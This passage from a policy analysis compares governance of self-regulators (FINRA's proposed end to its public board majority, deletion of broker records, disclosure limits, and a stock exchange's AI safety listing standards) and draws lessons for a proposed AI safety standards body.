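| Majority | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two |
| Seats | 11 public, 10 industry and the chief executive at present | From 5 public and 7 industry to 9 public and 10 industry, plus the chief executive |
| Longest consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |
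| Executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees | No industry majority | Industry majority allowed |
| Audit committee | Public majority and a public chair | No change |

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* is the source for the board's current size and the requirement for a public majority, and Bureaucracy Times is the source for the proposed rules.

A shift of two or three seats would change what each side could do alone. The vote counts here assume that every governor attends and has one vote, and that a rule needs a simple majority. On today's board of 22, the public governors and the chief executive have 12 votes and could pass a rule that all ten industry governors oppose. Under the proposal they could not do this, whatever the board's size. They would lose by seven votes to six on a board of 13 and tie on a board of 20. Whenever industry governors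 held two more seats than public governors, they could also pass a rule that everyone else opposed.

Industry governors on FINRA's board do not always agree with one another. Member firms elect seven of them, of whom three represent small firms, one medium-sized firms and three large firms, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). In 2010, three independent candidates from small firms beat the candidates backed by FINRA's nominating committee. A brokerage with ten employees may want simpler paperwork, while a large bank may not mind paperwork that its smaller competitors struggle to complete.

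The change to the nominating committee could matter more than the extra seats. The board, not the member firms, appoints the public governors from candidates the nominating committee has chosen, as FINRA explains on its website. If industry governors had a majority on both the committee and the board, they could decide who represented the public.

### FINRA's reasons

FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient, add industry expertise and let more kinds of firm take part. It also argues that the original reason for a public majority has weakened because FINRA no longer owns Nasdaq. Professional staff now make the enforcement decisions, and FINRA thinks these staff, its independent adjudicators, its internal auditors and the SEC would keep regulation independent of the industry.

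The sale of Nasdaq removed a serious conflict of interest, because NASD had to police dealers whose business its own market needed. FINRA has no such market. But the SEC also found in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over how NASD regulated them, and that conflict remains because FINRA's members are still the firms it regulates.

The argument about staff is better. If board members cannot interfere in a case, an industry majority cannot save a particular firm from punishment. But the board approves FINRA's proposed rules before they go to the SEC, so the majority could still protect firms by rejecting rules they might otherwise be punished for breaking.

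In 2016, by contrast, FINRA considered the balance between insiders and outsiders on another of its bodies important enough to change the rules to add one seat. Its National Adjudicatory Council, which hears appeals in disciplinary cases, then had 14 members, half of them from the industry. FINRA proposed the extra seat to give people from outside the industry a majority, and the SEC agreed in an order available on GovInfo.

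Some critics doubt that the present public majority makes FINRA independent. Stoltmann and Edwards wrote in *FINRA Governance Review*, published by an association of lawyers who represent investors, that FINRA's governance "allows the securities industry to exert substantial control over FINRA's operations". They argued that public governors can share the industry's outlook without working for a brokerage firm. If they are right, the filing would remove less protection than it appears to from the seat count, but choosing different public governors would be a better remedy than having fewer of them.

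The SEC published the proposal on 10 November and asked for comments by 4 December, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, and it has received some. FINRA notes that the SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide on a filing that needs its approval, so the decision could come as late as July 2027. FINRA has separately applied to be released from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board and committees, but not from the one that protects its audit committee.

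### Making a separation last

NASD separated itself from the industry in two ways. Giving up its stock market has proved much more durable than the other change, because its successor, FINRA, would have to buy or build a market to reverse it. FINRA can reverse the other change if the SEC agrees to new by-laws and an exemption from an old order, which later commissioners can lift.

The public governors have not prevented the attempt either. FINRA's board has to approve a proposal before the staff file it. The ten industry governors and the chief executive hold only 11 of the board's 22 votes, so if everyone was present, at least one public governor must have supported the filing. That governor may sincerely have thought the change was sensible. But a majority is a weak safeguard if its members can vote to give it up, especially if they were chosen by the board they are supposed to balance.

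Congress can make a board's composition harder to change by writing it into law. The statute that created the PCAOB allows only two of its five members to be accountants, and the SEC cannot raise that number. The SEC still replaced the members and cut the budget, so a law of this kind protects a board better against the industry than against the government.

SAFA has no supervisor to stop its founders from changing its board, so its charter would have to do so. Three provisions would help:

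- Someone outside the body, such as a group of universities or consumer organisations, chooses the public governors.
- An outside trustee has to agree before the founders can change the make-up of the board.
- The body owns its money, test equipment and records, so that it can carry on if the founders leave.

Customers such as banks and government departments could write into their contracts that they will stop accepting SAFA's certificates if the public loses its majority on the board. The founders would then have something to lose by taking back control. If Congress granted an antitrust exemption, that could also end as soon as the board no longer met the conditions.

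These provisions would also make it harder to correct a mistake. AI is changing quickly, and a board designed in 2026 may later lack people with the right knowledge. The charter could require a public review every five years, in which the trustee hears from people outside the industry before agreeing to any change. This would be slower than a vote of the founders, but the board's composition rarely needs to change as quickly as testing does.

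### Deleted records

Most people have to judge a self-regulator by what it publishes. FINRA runs a free database called BrokerCheck, where investors can look up customer complaints and penalties against a broker. But a broker can ask to have a customer's complaint deleted, for instance because it was false. An arbitrator considers the request but may hear only the broker's side, because a customer who has already settled the dispute gains nothing by turning up to oppose it.

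Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who got a record deleted were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. If 1 in 100 average brokers did so over some period, more than 3 in 100 of those with deleted records would. Most would still do nothing wrong, but an investor choosing between two brokers would want to know whether either had a record deleted.

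The finding shows that the deleted records contained a useful warning. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, those brokers should have behaved much like everyone else afterwards. The finding does not show that deletion caused the later misconduct. Most brokers have no complaints, so anyone with one is likely to look worse than average.

In 2022 FINRA proposed stricter conditions for deleting customer complaints, and the SEC asked for more analysis before deciding (FindKnowDo, *SEC Opens New Comment Period for FINRA Proposal on Expunging Customer Complaint*, 2022). The new conditions took effect in 2023. In late 2024 FINRA began giving some customers the official record of a deletion hearing on request, which at least lets them see what the broker told the arbitrator.

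An AI standards body that kept a public list of incidents would face similar requests. A developer might argue that an incident was trivial, that a user caused it or that a journalist misunderstood it. The body could keep the entry and add the developer's reply and its own conclusion. Readers could then discount a weak complaint, and researchers could later check whether developers with many disputed incidents went on to have serious ones.

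### What a body can publish

Outsiders can learn little from a self-regulator's published rules about how it treats its members. Publishing rules is the easiest kind of disclosure, but self-regulators often describe themselves as transparent because they do it.

| What the body publishes | What outsiders can check | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether the rules look strict and fair | Whether anyone follows them |
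| Individual decisions, with reasons | Whether similar cases get similar treatment | Who pushed for the decision |
| Votes and recusals | Whether industry and public governors disagree, and whether people with an interest stood aside | What happened before the vote |
| Test results | Which products did badly, and whether the body acted | Whether the tests were good |
| Data for outside researchers | Whether there is a pattern across many cases | Anything the body never recorded |

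CARA publishes little beyond its rules, ratings and brief descriptions, while FINRA also publishes its arbitrators' names and awards. But customers who lose cannot learn why from an award that gives no reasons. In *Reforming FINRA*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) thought that FINRA lacked the transparency and due process normally expected of a regulator. He wanted arbitrators to set out the facts they had found and explain how those facts led to the award. He also wanted the SEC and, to a limited extent, the courts to be able to review the result.

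The pressure to disclose more has sometimes come from the regulated firms. In 2010 FINRA's members voted on seven proposals, including ones to open board meetings to the public, disclose top executives' pay and appoint an independent inspector general. Each won at least 67 percent of the vote, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers want action on Finra proxy proposals*. The board had urged members to reject them, and the votes were not binding, so it did not have to act (InvestmentNews, *Finra proxy proposals may never see the light of day*, 2010). By November 2017 FINRA had begun to publish more detail before and after board meetings and more about how it selected governors, though it writes these summaries itself and chooses what to leave out.

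Publishing each governor's vote could expose industry governors to outside pressure, the same concern that keeps most of CARA's raters anonymous. An engineer from Google who sat on SAFA's board might vote for a strict test in a secret ballot but hesitate if Google could see the vote. SAFA could instead publish totals for each group. If readers saw that industry governors voted six to one against a test and public governors voted five to none for it, they would learn most of what they needed to know. SAFA should still name governors who recuse themselves, so that the public can check whether those with a financial interest stood aside.

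The most valuable decisions for an AI industry body to publish would be its exceptions. If it let a developer release a model that had failed a test, it could explain which safeguards persuaded it. The next developer with a similar result could then ask for the same treatment, and the body would need a reason to refuse.

### What has to stay secret

Publishing some test results would help attackers. If a model gives useful advice on making a virus more contagious, publishing the prompts and answers would spread that advice. Attackers could also use a method for getting around a model's safeguards, at least until the developer fixes the weakness, or details about how a company protects its model from theft. Test questions also have to stay private, for the reason Hassabis gave.

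Little of this secrecy needs to cover the verdict. Suppose a model fails a test of biological danger. The body could publish the date, the kind of test, the failure, what the developer promised to change and whether the model passed a retest. It would withhold the questions, the answers and the organism. Attackers could use even a bare verdict to choose which model to try, so the body might delay publication until the developer had added safeguards, with a fixed limit so that the verdict isn't withheld permanently.

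Someone outside the body would have to check the material it withholds, because otherwise the body could hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. In the United States, the obvious candidates are the Commerce Department's testing center and the national laboratories, since they can employ people with security clearances. They could repeat some of the tests and publish a sentence saying whether they agreed with the body's verdict. Government officials have occasionally played a similar role by reading INPO's confidential assessments of nuclear plants.

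Government checkers have their own interests, and the present administration has threatened companies for being too cautious. A small panel of academic researchers with clearances could do the same work under less political pressure, provided its members did not consult for AI companies. Allied governments could also send examiners, which might make those governments more willing to accept an American body's certificates. Whoever does the checking needs the right to publish a disagreement, because otherwise the public would learn only that a check had taken place.

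Other information is secret for commercial reasons, such as how a developer trained its model or when it plans to launch the next one. Examiners may need to see some of it, but competitors should not. The body's rules would have to distinguish trade secrets from information a developer wants to withhold only to avoid bad publicity, and they would have to do so before the first difficult case arose.

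### A stock exchange's AI rules

An existing SRO may require some of this disclosure before SAFA opens. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting, according to the exchange's press release, which Traders Magazine published on 1 December as *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

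Stock exchanges are SROs under US securities law, and the SEC reviews their rules. To list its shares on an exchange, a company agrees to follow the exchange's listing rules, which already cover matters such as independent directors. An exchange can therefore impose a new duty on listed companies without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. It ordinarily punishes a serious breach by removing the company's shares from the exchange, which matters to a company with many shareholders.

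However, a company that dislikes the standards can list its shares on another exchange, and a private company does not need an exchange at all. Exchanges compete for listings, so a strict one risks losing the companies it most wants to examine. The standards would work better if larger exchanges copied them or big investors asked companies to accept them.

Investors are also an imperfect substitute for the public, because they want to know about risks that could cost the company money, such as a lawsuit or the theft of a model. They care about dangers to other people only if the company might have to pay for the harm. Public reports would still be useful to everyone else, since journalists and legislators can read them too.

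The evidence from the chemical industry and Gujarat suggests that the examination will be more useful if examiners test the safeguards instead of only reading the policies, and if companies do not hire their own examiners.

### Six designs compared

The verdicts in this table are about how well each arrangement protects the public and outside companies from control by members. The Lawfare column follows Thomas's July version. "Not stated" means the published accounts cited here leave the point open.

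| | CARA | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA as reported | Lawfare design | Long-Term Stock Exchange filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board control | Weak: studios' and cinema owners' associations choose its chair | Strong for now: public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Strong: independent majority | Not stated | Mixed: independent majority, but industry governors can block candidates | Not stated |
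| Funding | Mixed: a fee for each film | Mixed: compulsory fees, but it keeps its fines | Mixed: mostly industry money, with no method of collection stated | Not stated | Strong: a charge on suppliers of computing power | Not stated |
| Choice of examiner | Strong: CARA picks the raters | Mixed: its own staff inspect firms, but firms help choose arbitrators | Strong: the body tests models, with federal help | Not stated | Mixed: developers run release tests, and the SRO's staff audit training | Independent examiner; who chooses it is not stated |
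| Disclosure | Mixed: rules, ratings and brief descriptions, but no votes or first ratings | Mixed: rules, penalties and awards, but brokers can get complaints deleted | Secret tests; publication of results not stated | Not stated | Mixed: public comment on rules; publication of results not stated | Promising: annual public reporting, with the details not stated |
| Sanctions | Mixed: can revoke ratings and suspend companies | Strong: fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not stated | Strong: the supervisor can fine developers and suspend models | Not stated |
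| Outside review | Weak: private mediation and arbitration | Strong: the SEC, then federal courts | Mixed: federal oversight, with appeals not stated | Weak: no government oversight | Strong: a public agency, then the courts | Mixed: the SEC reviews the rules; review of examinations not stated |
| Openness to non-members | Mixed: anyone can submit a film, but members' films have had milder ratings | Mixed: nearly all brokerage firms have to join | Strong: the same thresholds for every developer | Weak: founders would set thresholds that could later apply to outsiders | Mixed: foreign developers must comply but cannot vote | Weak: applies only to companies listed on the exchange |
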